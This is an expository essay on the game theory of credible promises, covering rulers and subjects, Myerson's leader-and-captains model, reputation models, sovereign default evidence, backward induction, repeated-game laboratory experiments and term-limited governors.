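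Suppose the ruler pays 24 instead of 30 and blames a bad harvest. Some of his subjects think he has broken his promise, while others think he has made a reasonable adjustment. If only the first group stops working, its members lose what he is still paying them and probably gain nothing. They expect this, so they keep working. The ruler can go on reducing the payment as long as each cut leaves his subjects divided.

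The ruler can also divide his subjects on purpose. Suppose the subjects are northerners and southerners. The ruler owes each group 15 per period, and working costs each group 5. He loses 60 if both withdraw but only 10 if one does, because the other group can keep most of the mines and ports running. If he stops paying the southerners, they withdraw, and he gives the northerners 18 instead of 15. His income after transfers rises from 70 to 72 per period, and the northerners' gain rises from 10 to 13.

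The northerners can trust the ruler to keep paying them, because once the southerners are gone, losing the northerners too would cost him 50. They are in the same position as the merchants who could safely trade through a boycott. They will side with the southerners only if they expect to need the southerners' help one day, or if both groups already regard a breach against one as a breach against both.

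A constitution or a pact between rival parties can help by stating in advance what both sides will resist. Weingast applies the argument to the Glorious Revolution, among other cases. Parliament's threat to remove a king was credible only if people who disagreed about much else could agree on what counted as a violation.

The people who need to coordinate may be inside the government. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, consider the police, soldiers and other officials who must carry out a ruler's orders. An official who takes part in torture or killing may be punished if the ruler later loses power, which is more likely if other officials carry out their orders half-heartedly. The more an official expects his colleagues to obey, the more reason he has to obey too. A well-known law against torture can lead officials to expect less obedience from one another,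 and so to obey less themselves, even if nobody is certain that a court will ever enforce it.

### The leader and his captains

The group that matters most to a ruler may be smaller still. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader's promises to the armed supporters who put him in power. The leader rules an island that yields revenue of R = 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, on average once every five years (λ = 0.2 a year), and he must defeat each one in battle to stay in power.

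The leader needs captains for this. Each battle costs a captain 5, and in return the leader promises him a yearly income for as long as the leader rules. The leader's chance of winning, p, rises with the number of captains he has relative to his rival, and is 0.5 when the two sides are equal. Myerson measures impatience with a discount rate, r, which is lower for more patient rulers and is set here at 0.05 a year. With these figures and an even chance of winning, the lowest income a captain will fight for is 2.5 a year.

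Between battles the leader can govern without his captains, so he is tempted to stop paying them. Whether he resists depends on how the captains would respond if he cheated one of them.

| Type of leader | Response if he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain leaves, and the others do not find out | About 12 |
| Weak court | All the captains refuse to fight in the next battle | About 16 |
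| Strong court | The captains bring him down at once | About 38 |

A court here is any regular gathering where the leader's supporters learn how he has treated each of them. An absolute leader has no court, so he can drop a few captains without alarming the rest. If he had promised 2.5 a year to each of 30 captains and faced a rival with 30, he would do best to keep only about 21. Captains who foresee this expect to fight outnumbered, so they want higher pay. Once rivals have more than about 12 captains, no pay is both high enough to attract supporters and low enough for the leader to want to keep paying it.

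When leaders with strong courts compete, each ends up with 30 captains. He pays them a total of 75 a year, or 83 percent of revenue, and keeps 15. Allowing for the chance that he will lose a battle, this income is worth 100 to him today. If he had only a weak court, he could stop paying everyone and keep the full 90 until the next challenger defeated him. That would be worth 360, so no captain would believe his promise to share 75. A leader with a strong court would be overthrown as soon as he stopped paying and would get nothing, so he keeps paying.

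Myerson concludes that an ambitious leader has reason to create a body that could remove him, because without one he cannot recruit enough supporters to win. He acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their courtiers, and suggests they did so by spreading suspicion to keep others from acting together. He sees such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. After Stalin's death, the Soviet party elite gained more secure privileges, as the model would predict.

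A leader may also try to bribe or crush his court. Bandeira (2024) argues in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* that the threat of punishment after a breach is not enough to stop a powerful leader, and that some people must have a reason to block him beforehand. In his model, legislators oppose an unexpected tax increase because one of them may replace the leader who tried to impose it.

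The voting rule then determines how hard it is for a leader to get round them. In a legislature of a hundred that requires unanimity, he would have to bribe all hundred members to pass the tax, but he could instead repress a single objector. If one vote were enough to pass it, he could bribe one member. Majority rule makes him either bribe 51 members or repress at least 50, so both options are hard. A constitution can still fail. Bandeira gives the example of Sudan, where the army agreed in 2019 to share power with civilian leaders and then took it back in a coup in 2021.

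### When challengers stop coming

Myerson's model also shows what happens to a leader with a weak court as challenges become rarer. If he pays his captains a total of W a year, he keeps R − W and survives each challenge with probability p. If he pays nothing, he keeps all of R until the first challenge removes him. He keeps his promise only if

(R − W)/(r + λ − λp) ≥ R/(r + λ),

which simplifies to

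W/R ≤ pλ/(r + λ).

The factor λ/(r + λ) is the value today of receiving 1 when the next challenger arrives. Multiplying it by p gives the present value of the captains' help in surviving that challenge, as a share of what the leader would lose if overthrown. He will not pay them more than this. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the limit is as follows.

| Challenge rate, λ | Average time between challenges | Largest share of revenue he will pay |
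|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 33% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | About 8% |
| 0 | No challenges | 0% |

As the challenge rate λ falls, the leader expects to need his captains later, even if they are as brave and united as before. At λ = 0, he expects never to need them. A more patient leader would pay more at any positive challenge rate, but patience makes no difference when the rate is zero.

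A strong court protects its members much better. By Myerson's formula, competing leaders with strong courts would still pay out about 77 percent of revenue at λ = 0.01, because the courtiers can remove a leader without waiting for an outside challenger. But this protection depends on the leader needing them to stay in power. Myerson notes that a leader who could replace his captains at no cost, perhaps with machines, would have no reason to pay any of them.

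### Promises to supporters and promises to everyone else

In Myerson's model, the leader makes promises only to his armed supporters. The revenue they share comes from the island's peasants, who are promised nothing. A leader who pays his captains 83 percent of his revenue is no more generous to the population than one who keeps it all.

Courtiers could still protect outsiders by treating a broken promise to an outsider as a broken promise to themselves. Myerson thinks a formal constitution can work this way. If a leader has always claimed to obey it, his supporters may take a violation as a sign that he will cheat them next. But they may equally regard the victims as strangers, in which case he loses no support at court by cheating them.

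Supporters may also have reasons to keep others out. Myerson considers an oligarchy in which all members share the revenue equally, so each new member reduces what the others receive. The members accept a weaker regime in return for a larger share. With the same figures as before, competing oligarchies settle on 18 members each, compared with 30 captains for competing leaders with strong courts.

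Some protections spread from elites to the wider population. English common law developed around 1160, when Henry II needed to assure the former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally, and others later gained the same rights. Myerson notes that military competition has often led states to extend political rights, because states at war needed larger forces and had to earn their loyalty. A regime that can defend itself with a small force lacks this reason to share power.

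## Reputation: beliefs about what kind of ruler this is

In the game so far, the subjects have known that their ruler is an opportunist, who keeps promises only when doing so benefits him. They look at his record only to decide whether to withdraw. People often call this record his reputation, but they also use the word for a belief about his character, such as whether he is an opportunist or someone who keeps his word even when breaking it would benefit him. The merchants who lent to James I in 1617 could have refused him a second loan to punish him, or because they had concluded that he was not a man who repaid his debts.

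After a breach, subjects who withdraw as a punishment can accept compensation and go back to work, because they have learned nothing new about the ruler. But if they had thought he might be honest, they now know that he isn't, and compensation does not change that. A belief about character can also restrain a ruler when everyone knows which round will be the last, which the threat of punishment alone cannot do in this game.

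### Two rounds with an unknown ruler

Suppose the game lasts two rounds, with the same payoffs as before and δ = 0.9. The subjects think there is a probability p that the ruler is honest and will pay 30 whenever they cooperate. Otherwise he is an opportunist.

An opportunist keeps the transfer in round two because no round follows. The subjects therefore expect to receive 30p for work that costs them 10, and they cooperate if p is at least c/T = 10/30 = 1/3. If they were certain that he was an opportunist, they would withdraw in round two whatever he had done in round one, so he would have no reason to pay in round one either.

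Suppose p is 0.4. The subjects expect either type of ruler to pay in round one, so they learn nothing when he pays. They still think the chance of honesty is 0.4, and they cooperate again. An opportunist who pays in round one gets 70 and then 100, which is worth 160 today. If he kept the first transfer, he would reveal his type and get 100 and then 40, worth 136. He therefore pays in round one and defaults in round two.

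Now suppose p is only 0.2. If an opportunist always paid in round one, the subjects' belief would stay at 0.2 and they would withdraw in round two, so he would have paid for nothing. If he never paid, a payment would prove that the ruler was honest, and an opportunist would gain by making one. In equilibrium he has to be unpredictable. He pays with probability 0.5, and after a payment the subjects revise their belief to

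0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

After the ruler pays, the subjects think he is more likely to be honest than they did before, but still twice as likely to be an opportunist as to be honest. This one-in-three chance of honesty is the lowest at which they will cooperate in round two. It leaves them indifferent between working and withdrawing, and they cooperate with probability 5/9. The opportunist is then indifferent about paying, since a 5/9 chance of gaining 54 is worth exactly the 30 he pays.

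### How little doubt is enough

At p = 0.2 the subjects would refuse to work if there were only one round, but they work in the first of two. They expect to be paid in round one with probability 0.6, because an opportunist may pay to protect his reputation. When p is below 1/3, the probability of payment in round one is 3p. The subjects work if 3p is at least 1/3, so a prior belief of 1/9 is enough. Each extra round divides the necessary belief by three, so with N rounds to go it is (1/3)^N.

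| Rounds to go | Lowest chance of an honest ruler at which subjects cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 0.05% |

This method comes from Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), which studies a company with shops in many towns that faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. A price war costs the company more than sharing the market, so it would never start one if everyone knew it cared only about profit. But if competitors see a slight chance that it enjoys price wars, it will fight so that later competitors still think this is possible, and nearly all of them will stay away. In one example, a chance of one in a thousand deters a competitor as long as more than ten rounds remain.

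With the same one-in-a-thousand doubt and twenty rounds to play, an opportunist in the ruler's game always pays in the first thirteen rounds and may default only in the last seven. Subjects therefore learn nothing about the ruler's character from the first thirteen payments.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the same pattern where both sides can cheat. In their model, one player thinks the other may be following tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. The number of rounds in which anyone cheats then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Cooperation can survive even if both players know that neither is committed to tit-for-tat, provided each is unsure what the other knows. Subjects may therefore know that their ruler is an opportunist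 and still go along with the pretence, because they gain from it too.

But an opportunist keeps up the pretence only because the subjects have leverage. The condition T ≤ δL still applies, so if leverage fell to 20, he would keep the first transfer whatever his subjects believed about him.

The results also depend on what the subjects believe about the ruler at the start. Kreps and Wilson admit that game theory cannot supply this belief, and they suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing it cleverly. They also concede that their company's reputation is powerful partly because a single failure to fight destroys it, which gives the company a lot to lose.

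### What a patient ruler can secure

The folk theorem allows permanent distrust however patient the ruler is. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that a small doubt about his character can rule it out. In the paper's model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once but can see everything that happened before. The opponents think he might always take the action he would most like to commit to. If he is patient enough, he gets almost as much in every equilibrium as he would from a binding commitment.

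Manea (2016) proves this in the lecture slides *Reputation* by counting the periods in which opponents can keep doubting. Suppose that subjects can see each year whether the ruler has set money aside for anyone who works, even in years when nobody does. They start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that he is honest, and they refuse to work only in years when they think the chance of payment is 1/3 or less. Each time they refuse and then see that the money is there, their belief that he is honest at least triples, from 1 percent to at least 3, 9, 27 and then 81 percent. A fifth tripling would take it above 100 percent, so if the money is always there, they can refuse to work in at most four years.

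Any ruler can therefore set the money aside every year and expect, at worst, 40 a year for four years and 70 a year after that. At δ = 0.9 this is worth as much as a steady income of about 60 a year, and at δ = 0.99 about 69. Both are much better than the 40 a year he would get under permanent distrust.

In the original game, however, subjects who withdraw never find out whether the ruler would have paid. He could hand them 30 anyway, but if they expected that, they would have no reason to work. Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs modifying when one side moves first. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, adds that when the trusting side moves first, reputation models still allow equilibria in which the long-lived player gets only his minmax payoff. Subjects may therefore never give even an honest ruler a chance to show that he would pay.

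Similar trouble arises if subjects can emigrate or either side can end the relationship in some other way. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when players' actions can end the game for good, the long-lived player may be unable to build a reputation. Without strong assumptions about how the game ends, the model narrows down the possible outcomes little more than the folk theorem does.

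### Why reputations wear away

Subjects may also be unable to tell whether a missing payment is the ruler's fault. Suppose the money arrives in nine years out of ten under an honest ruler, because thieves sometimes take it on the way, and in six years out of ten under an opportunist, who sometimes keeps it. If subjects think there is a 50 percent chance that the ruler is honest, one year without money lowers that to 20 percent. If they start at 99 percent, it falls only to 96 percent. An opportunist whom subjects almost fully trust can therefore skip a payment and lose little of that trust.

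He can do this every year, but over a century the money would then fail to arrive about forty times instead of ten, and the subjects would work out what he was. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that this happens generally. If opponents observe a player's conduct only through noisy signals, he cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour he would have no reason to choose in a single round, because they will almost certainly learn his type in the end. If they observe him perfectly, he can keep such a reputation, because any lapse reveals his type at once.

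This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns what a very patient player can expect at the start of the game. He may keep a good reputation for so long that its eventual loss hardly matters to him, though it matters a good deal to the subjects who are alive when he loses it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation needs a source of new uncertainty, such as a chance that the player's type will change. The accession of a new king would create such uncertainty.

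### Rulers who are all tempted to cheat

These models assume that the subjects think their ruler might be someone who keeps his promises no matter what. Pei drops this assumption and lets every type of player gain from a betrayal. The types differ only in how much they lose by behaving well, and their opponents do not know which type they face.

Suppose paying 30 feels like a loss of 30 to an ordinary opportunist but only 12 to a proud ruler, because he dislikes breaking his word. Pei shows that the most a patient ruler can earn depends on his own cost of paying and the lowest cost his subjects think possible. The probability they assign to the proud ruler does not matter, as long as it is above zero. In this example, a very patient opportunist could average up to about 83 per period, compared with at most 70 if his subjects knew he was an opportunist.

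He earns the extra 13 by sometimes cheating. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the ruler pays until he has a good reputation, defaults, then pays again to rebuild it. He can recover because the subjects expect even the proud ruler to default occasionally, so a single default doesn't show them which kind he is. A ruler with a good reputation may therefore be one who has learned how often he can default and still recover it.

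### Paying the powerless because others are watching

Kreps and Wilson's company fights a price war with one competitor to deter competitors in the next towns, even though the one it defeats can do nothing more to it. Similarly, a ruler may keep a promise to people who cannot hurt him because others who can are watching.

Suppose he has promised 30 per period to pensioners who have no leverage at all. He also relies on lenders, whose loans are worth L = 60 to him each period. Let s be the amount by which cheating the pensioners raises the chance that the lenders leave for good. He then pays the pensioners as long as

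T ≤ δsL.

At δ = 0.9, the ruler will pay 30 only if s is at least 56 percent. If s is 25 percent, he will pay at most 13.5. If he doesn't need loans, L is zero and he will pay nothing, however shocked the lenders are.

The lenders may also have little reason to be alarmed. With leverage of 60, they know that even an opportunist will honour a promise of up to 54 to them. When the ruler cheats the pensioners, the lenders learn that he is an opportunist, but they can still lend to him. The lenders, who have the most power to punish him, may therefore care least about his character. The people with the strongest reason to worry are those who expect to be in the pensioners' position one day, such as soldiers who will retire on a promised pension, or lenders who might lose their leverage before a long loan falls due.

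The ruler also has to count what he owes the audience. If he has promised the lenders 40 per period, and they would stop lending if he broke a promise to anyone, he will honour promises of at most 54 in total, which leaves 14 for the pensioners. If he has promised the pensioners 30, he does best to cheat both groups, since cheating either one loses him the loans.

*Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1998) uses this kind of spillover to answer Bulow and Rogoff, who had argued that a country able to save abroad gains by defaulting. Cole and Kehoe call a reputation "partial" if conduct in one relationship affects trust only in that relationship, and "general" if a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in all of them. They show that a general reputation can support large debts even when a partial one supports none.

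In the earlier example with good and bad harvests, the country that defaulted had an extra 9.55 to spend in every good year. If the default also made its workers or allies wary, and this cost the country 10 in every good year, it would do better to repay. This argument holds only if the country cannot replace these people as easily as it replaced its lenders, and if they think a government that cheats foreign banks is likely to cheat them too. Cole and Kehoe assume the second condition.

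### What defaults have cost governments

Foreign debt provides some of the best evidence of the penalties governments later face for breaking promises. For about thirty years, most studies found that these penalties were small. Defaulters did not face much higher interest rates afterwards and could often borrow again within two years. In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2013) reached a different conclusion by measuring the size of each default. They estimated the "haircut", the share of their claims' value that creditors lost, in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010.

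The average haircut in their 2011 working paper was 37 percent, but haircuts varied widely, and countries that imposed larger ones had more difficulty borrowing later. Those that imposed a haircut below 30 percent borrowed abroad again after 2.3 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest. More than half of those that imposed haircuts above 60 percent still had no access to foreign loans ten years later. A 40 percent haircut, compared with none, was associated with interest rates about 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year and 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

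These differences are large compared with those in earlier studies, but higher interest alone looks like a weak deterrent. Suppose a government owes 100 and refuses to pay 40 of it. Even if it immediately borrowed 100 again and paid the extra 2.7 points for seven years, the additional interest would be about 19, less than half of what it kept. Exclusion from borrowing may be a heavier penalty, at least for a government that needs to borrow, and damage to the wider economy may be heavier still. Trebesch and Zabel (2016) found that output fell by up to 10 percent more after "hard" defaults, in which governments treated creditors harshly, than after soft ones.

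It is also unclear how much of the cost comes from a change in beliefs about the government. Cruces and Trebesch controlled for debt, growth, credit ratings and political risk, among other things, but a country that imposes a large haircut may still be a worse risk for reasons they could not measure. They say they cannot tell whether they are observing punishment, reputation or neither.

Lenders seem to make allowances for bad times. Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, note that defaults have usually been partial and come in identifiably bad times, and that new loans have often followed soon after. This makes sense if lenders are judging character, since they learn less about a government that misses a payment during a famine than about one that does so in a boom. The penalty for default, whatever it is, has not made large losses rare. Graf von Luckner,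 Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, counted 327 restructurings since 1815 and found an average haircut of around 45 percent, with little change in the distribution over two centuries.

For the pensioners, the main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns how lenders react when a government cheats them. Cruces and Trebesch left out restructurings that mainly affected domestic creditors, and they did not study broken promises to citizens. Lenders might take a pension cut as a warning about the government's character, but they might also welcome it because it would leave more money to pay them.

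## The last period, in theory, in the laboratory and in office

The condition T ≤ δL assumes that the subjects will always have another chance to withdraw. If they will one day lose that chance for good, there is a last period in which their response can affect the ruler, and he has no reason to pay them in that period. If everyone knows when it will come, he may have no reason to pay them earlier either.

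### Working back from the end

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and both sides know it. If the subjects worked in round ten, the ruler would keep the 30 instead of paying them, because they would have no later round in which to punish him. The subjects foresee this and don't work. In round nine, the ruler knows that they will withdraw in round ten whether he pays or not, so he would keep the 30 then too, and again they don't work. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call it backward induction.

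The ruler gets 40 a round, worth about 261 today at δ = 0.9, instead of the 456 he would have had from keeping his promises for all ten rounds. The subjects get nothing instead of 20 a round. A longer game doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to a hundred rounds, and neither does a more patient ruler. With δ = 0.99, he would keep a promise of 59 if the game never ended, but he would pay nothing if it had a known end a century away.

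But the argument requires the subjects to be certain of a great deal. Before they refuse to work in round one, they must be sure that the ruler is an opportunist, that he expects them to withdraw in round two, that he knows what they expect of him in round three, and so on for ten rounds. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a slight doubt about his character is enough to undermine this reasoning, though the doubt only postpones an opportunist's default.

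### The chain-store paradox

Kreps and Wilson's company with shops in many towns comes from Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), in which competitors know that the company cares only about profit. The usual version has twenty towns, and Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works back from the last. There the company will share the market rather than start a price war, whatever has happened before, because it has no later competitors to deter. It therefore gains nothing by starting a price war in the nineteenth town to deter later competitors. The same applies to each earlier town, so the company never starts one.

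This seems wrong as a prediction. A company that started price wars in the first few towns would probably scare off most of the later competitors, and a competitor who had watched them would be rash to rely on backward induction. Selten called the conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing" and found the same problem in other games with a known end. He concluded that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

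The ruler's game raises the same puzzle. Backward induction implies that he will not pay in round one. If the subjects work anyway and he pays, he has done something the theory rules out. They might reasonably conclude that he does not reason as they had assumed, and work again in round two. But if a payment can have this effect, even a ruler who reasons perfectly has a motive to pay.

Rosenthal, replying to Selten in 1981, proposed that players estimate how likely each later move is and choose the best response to those estimates. In round nine of ten, paying costs the ruler 30. If the subjects work in round ten because he paid, he gains 60, which is worth 54 in round nine. He should therefore pay if he thinks paying raises the chance that they will work by at least 56 percentage points. Under strict backward induction the increase is zero, on the assumption that the subjects will withdraw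 whether or not he pays.

Kamiński (2017) reports that examples of this kind, backed by experiments, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games. The criticism applies to the early rounds, where the argument depends on long chains of prediction. It does not help the subjects in the last round, when they have already worked and the ruler can choose between 70 and 100 without having to predict anything.

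### When cooperation can survive a known end

Backward induction has such a drastic effect here because the last round has only one equilibrium, in which the subjects withdraw and the ruler would keep the transfer. In other games, the last round has several equilibria. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove that cooperation can then survive a known end. Under weak conditions, a long enough game can give the players, on average, almost any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels, much as in the folk theorem for games without an end. The players plan to finish with an equilibrium they like if everyone has cooperated, and with a worse one if anyone has not. The threat is credible because both outcomes are equilibria.

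The ruler's game has two such endings if working costs the subjects nothing (c = 0). The ruler keeps the transfer in round ten, so the subjects get 0 whether they work or withdraw, and either choice is an equilibrium. But the ruler gets 100 if they work and 40 if they withdraw. The subjects can therefore plan to work in round ten if he has made all nine earlier payments, and to withdraw otherwise. In round nine he gives up 30 for a round-ten gain with a present value of 54, so he pays. He has at least as much reason to pay in the earlier rounds, so he breaks his promise only in round ten.

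This depends on the cost being exactly zero. If working cost the subjects even 1, they would strictly prefer to stay at home in round ten, and the arrangement would unravel back to round one. Benoit and Krishna's conditions are sufficient for their result, but not all are necessary. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later found conditions that are both.

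A case close to c = 0 could arise if the subjects have a final choice that matters much more to the ruler than to them. Suppose a retiring governor wants his party to hold the office after him, and many voters care little which party wins. Those voters can use their votes to reward or punish him at almost no loss to themselves, even though he is not on the ballot.

But the ruler must still care about the outcome. If leverage is zero in the last round, he gets 100 whether the subjects work or withdraw. Even if there are two equilibria, he does equally well in both, so the subjects cannot influence his earlier actions by choosing between them.

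### An end that nobody can date

A ruler and his subjects rarely know exactly when the subjects' leverage will disappear. Suppose that after each period there is a chance h that it disappears for good, for example because the ruler gains a new source of revenue or a new weapon. From then on, the ruler collects 100 per period whatever the subjects do, and he pays them nothing.

When he decides whether to pay today, he can ignore this possibility, because he will enjoy the same 100 per period afterwards whether or not he has kept his word. His choice affects his later income only if leverage survives, which has probability 1 − h. The next period's stake of L is therefore worth δ(1 − h)L to him now, and the condition for a self-enforcing promise becomes

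T ≤ δ(1 − h)L.

At δ = 0.9 and L = 60, this gives the following limits. The last two columns describe a promise of 30.

| Chance that leverage vanishes, h | Largest transfer he will pay | Average number of payments of 30 | Value of the promise to the subjects today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | No end | 200 |
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 10 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 40.5 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The promise of 30 fails once h rises above about 44 percent. Below that, the ruler pays in full and on time while the subjects have leverage, then stops. At h = 0.1, the subjects can be sure of this period's payment, but the promise is worth only about half as much to them as it would be if their leverage were permanent. They cannot infer from his past payments what he will do after their leverage ends.

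An uncertain date protects the subjects only if the danger stays low enough. Suppose that h is 0.1 now, but everyone expects it to reach 0.5 in ten years and stay there. In year ten the ruler will not pay 30, so the subjects will not work that year or later. He therefore gains nothing by paying in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise fails now even though nobody knows when his leverage will vanish. A smaller promise might survive, since a transfer of 20 would still be self-enforcing at h = 0.5. But if h were going to rise above about 0.81, the ruler would not pay even enough to cover the subjects' cost of 10, and no promise would hold.

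### The end of a game and the end of leverage

The formula is the same as for a ruler who may lose power, with h replacing the chance that he loses it. It also applies to a game that stops, as when a farmer and a seasonal worker part and never meet again. In each case the player ignores whatever follows the last period because his conduct today will not change it.

What happens afterwards, however, is very different for everyone involved. A ruler who loses power has nothing left to share, and a worker who leaves a farm can look for another employer. If the subjects lose their leverage while the ruler stays in power, he still controls an income of 100 per period and could easily pay them 30 of it for decades. They still live under him and may need the money more than before, because he no longer needs their work.

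A ruler who expects to lose power has reason to delay losing it, but one who would gain by replacing his subjects has reason to bring forward the day when he no longer needs them.

If the two sides go on living together, the subjects' leverage may also return, because machines break down and new rivals appear. Suppose h is 0.5 and leverage, once lost, has a one-in-five chance of returning each period. Subjects who remember a broken promise can then withdraw when the ruler needs them again. This raises the largest transfer he will pay while he needs them from 27 to about 44, so he would keep the promise of 30 during those periods. The last period arrives only when he can be confident that he will never need or fear them again.

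### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

Experimenters can tell some people when a game will end and leave others uncertain. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, did this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In one version, mutual cooperation paid each player 65 points and mutual defection paid 35. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 100, and the cooperator earned 10. Students received a dollar for every 200 points.

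In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, the number of rounds was fixed and everyone knew it. Dal Bó matched the expected length of the two kinds of game. A game with a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so he compared it with a game of exactly four. No student played with the same partner in more than one game. The figures below leave out the first three games of each kind, when students were still learning.

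| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Students cooperated about one time in ten in the known last round, roughly the same rate as in single-round games. In the fourth round of the games of random length, when there might still be a fifth, they cooperated about one time in three. They also anticipated the ending, since they cooperated less in the first round when they knew there would be only four.

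The students' behaviour also followed the theory in finer detail. In the version above, the threat of permanent defection can sustain full cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least 54 percent. In a second version, with 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, the threshold is 45 percent. Dal Bó ran both versions with a 50 percent chance of continuing. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds in the second version, where theory allowed full cooperation, and in 3 percent of rounds in the first.

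These results are good evidence that people cheat more when they know nobody can respond, but poor evidence for complete backward induction, which predicts no cooperation at all in the four-round games. More than a third of first-round choices were cooperative, even after practice.

The prisoner's dilemma also differs from the ruler's game because in it both players can cheat and punish. The closest match is a trust game, in which one player must rely on the other to return a favour. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2001) on repeated trust games with an 80 percent chance of continuing, in which players used strategies where a breach sets off a period of punishment.

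### How slowly cooperation unravels

Students who play a few short games may not have had time to work out the consequences of a known end. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that players began to defect earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that they defected later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to settle the disagreement by reanalysing data on 340 people from five experiments and then running a new experiment at New York University.

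In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games and were randomly paired again before each one. The games lasted either four or eight rounds. Some students played an "easy" version and others a "difficult" one, in which defecting paid more and a player who cooperated with a defector lost more.

| Version | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | Rose to nearly 90% |
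| Easy, four rounds | Mostly 40–60%, with no clear trend |
| Difficult, eight rounds | Mostly 40–60%, with no clear trend |
| Difficult, four rounds | Soon fell to about 20% |

Embrey and colleagues found that experience had two effects at once in the easy eight-round games, where the rise in cooperation seems to contradict backward induction. At first, many students switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settled on a simple plan of cooperating as long as the other player did, then defecting from some chosen round onwards. This made cooperation more common in the early rounds. Meanwhile, students who expected their partner to defect in round seven learned to defect in round six. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

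Studies that measured only average cooperation mixed these two effects. The disagreement between earlier experiments is therefore weak evidence about whether backward induction occurred. Embrey and colleagues again found, in the experiments they reanalysed, that players learned to use such plans and that those who did began to defect earlier.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, rather than because people cannot think through so many steps. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing the easy four-round game with the difficult eight-round one. In both, trying to cooperate was worthwhile only if a player thought there was at least about a 40 percent chance that the other would cooperate conditionally. First-round cooperation was about the same in both games. If the difficulty of reasoning through more rounds explained the cooperation,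 students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

The subjects in the ruler's game face a similar calculation. Suppose there is no discounting, and they think the ruler will either pay in every round except the last or never pay, so they plan to stop working as soon as he misses a payment. In an eight-round game they stand to gain 130 if he is the paying kind and lose 10 if he is not, so they should work if they see at least a 7 percent chance that he will pay. In a four-round game the gain is only 50, so they need a 17 percent chance. They may therefore work for a ruler they distrust, even though they know he will not pay in the last round.

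Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned and used those estimates to simulate many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the easy eight-round version, it lasted for a thousand games, but only in the early rounds of each game. By the thousandth game, about 20 percent of players cooperated in round four and 1 percent in round eight.

Payoffs affected cooperation more than the students' personalities did. When Embrey and colleagues placed the simulated students from the easy eight-round games in the difficult version, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than fifty games. Removing the most cooperative students sped up the unravelling only a little. This suggests that the doubt Kreps and Wilson described, in which the chance that a few people are honest keeps everyone else in line, explains only part of the cooperation.

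People who really play for that long may not behave like the simulated students. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as in shorter experiments, but this shift stopped after about a week. About 40 percent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who refused to join in the shift. It is hard to infer from games played for small sums whether a ruler would be one of them, and a population has only one ruler, so it cannot rely on the average.

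### Governors and mayors in their last term

Term limits create something like a last period in real politics, because voters can no longer threaten to remove an official who cannot run again, often called a lame duck. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared American governors who could run again with those who could not, using data from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending changed when the governor was a lame duck, but only if he was a Democrat. State income was lower in those terms. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported that the Democratic Party seemed to lose votes after a lame-duck Democrat, so voters may have punished the party when they could no longer punish the governor.

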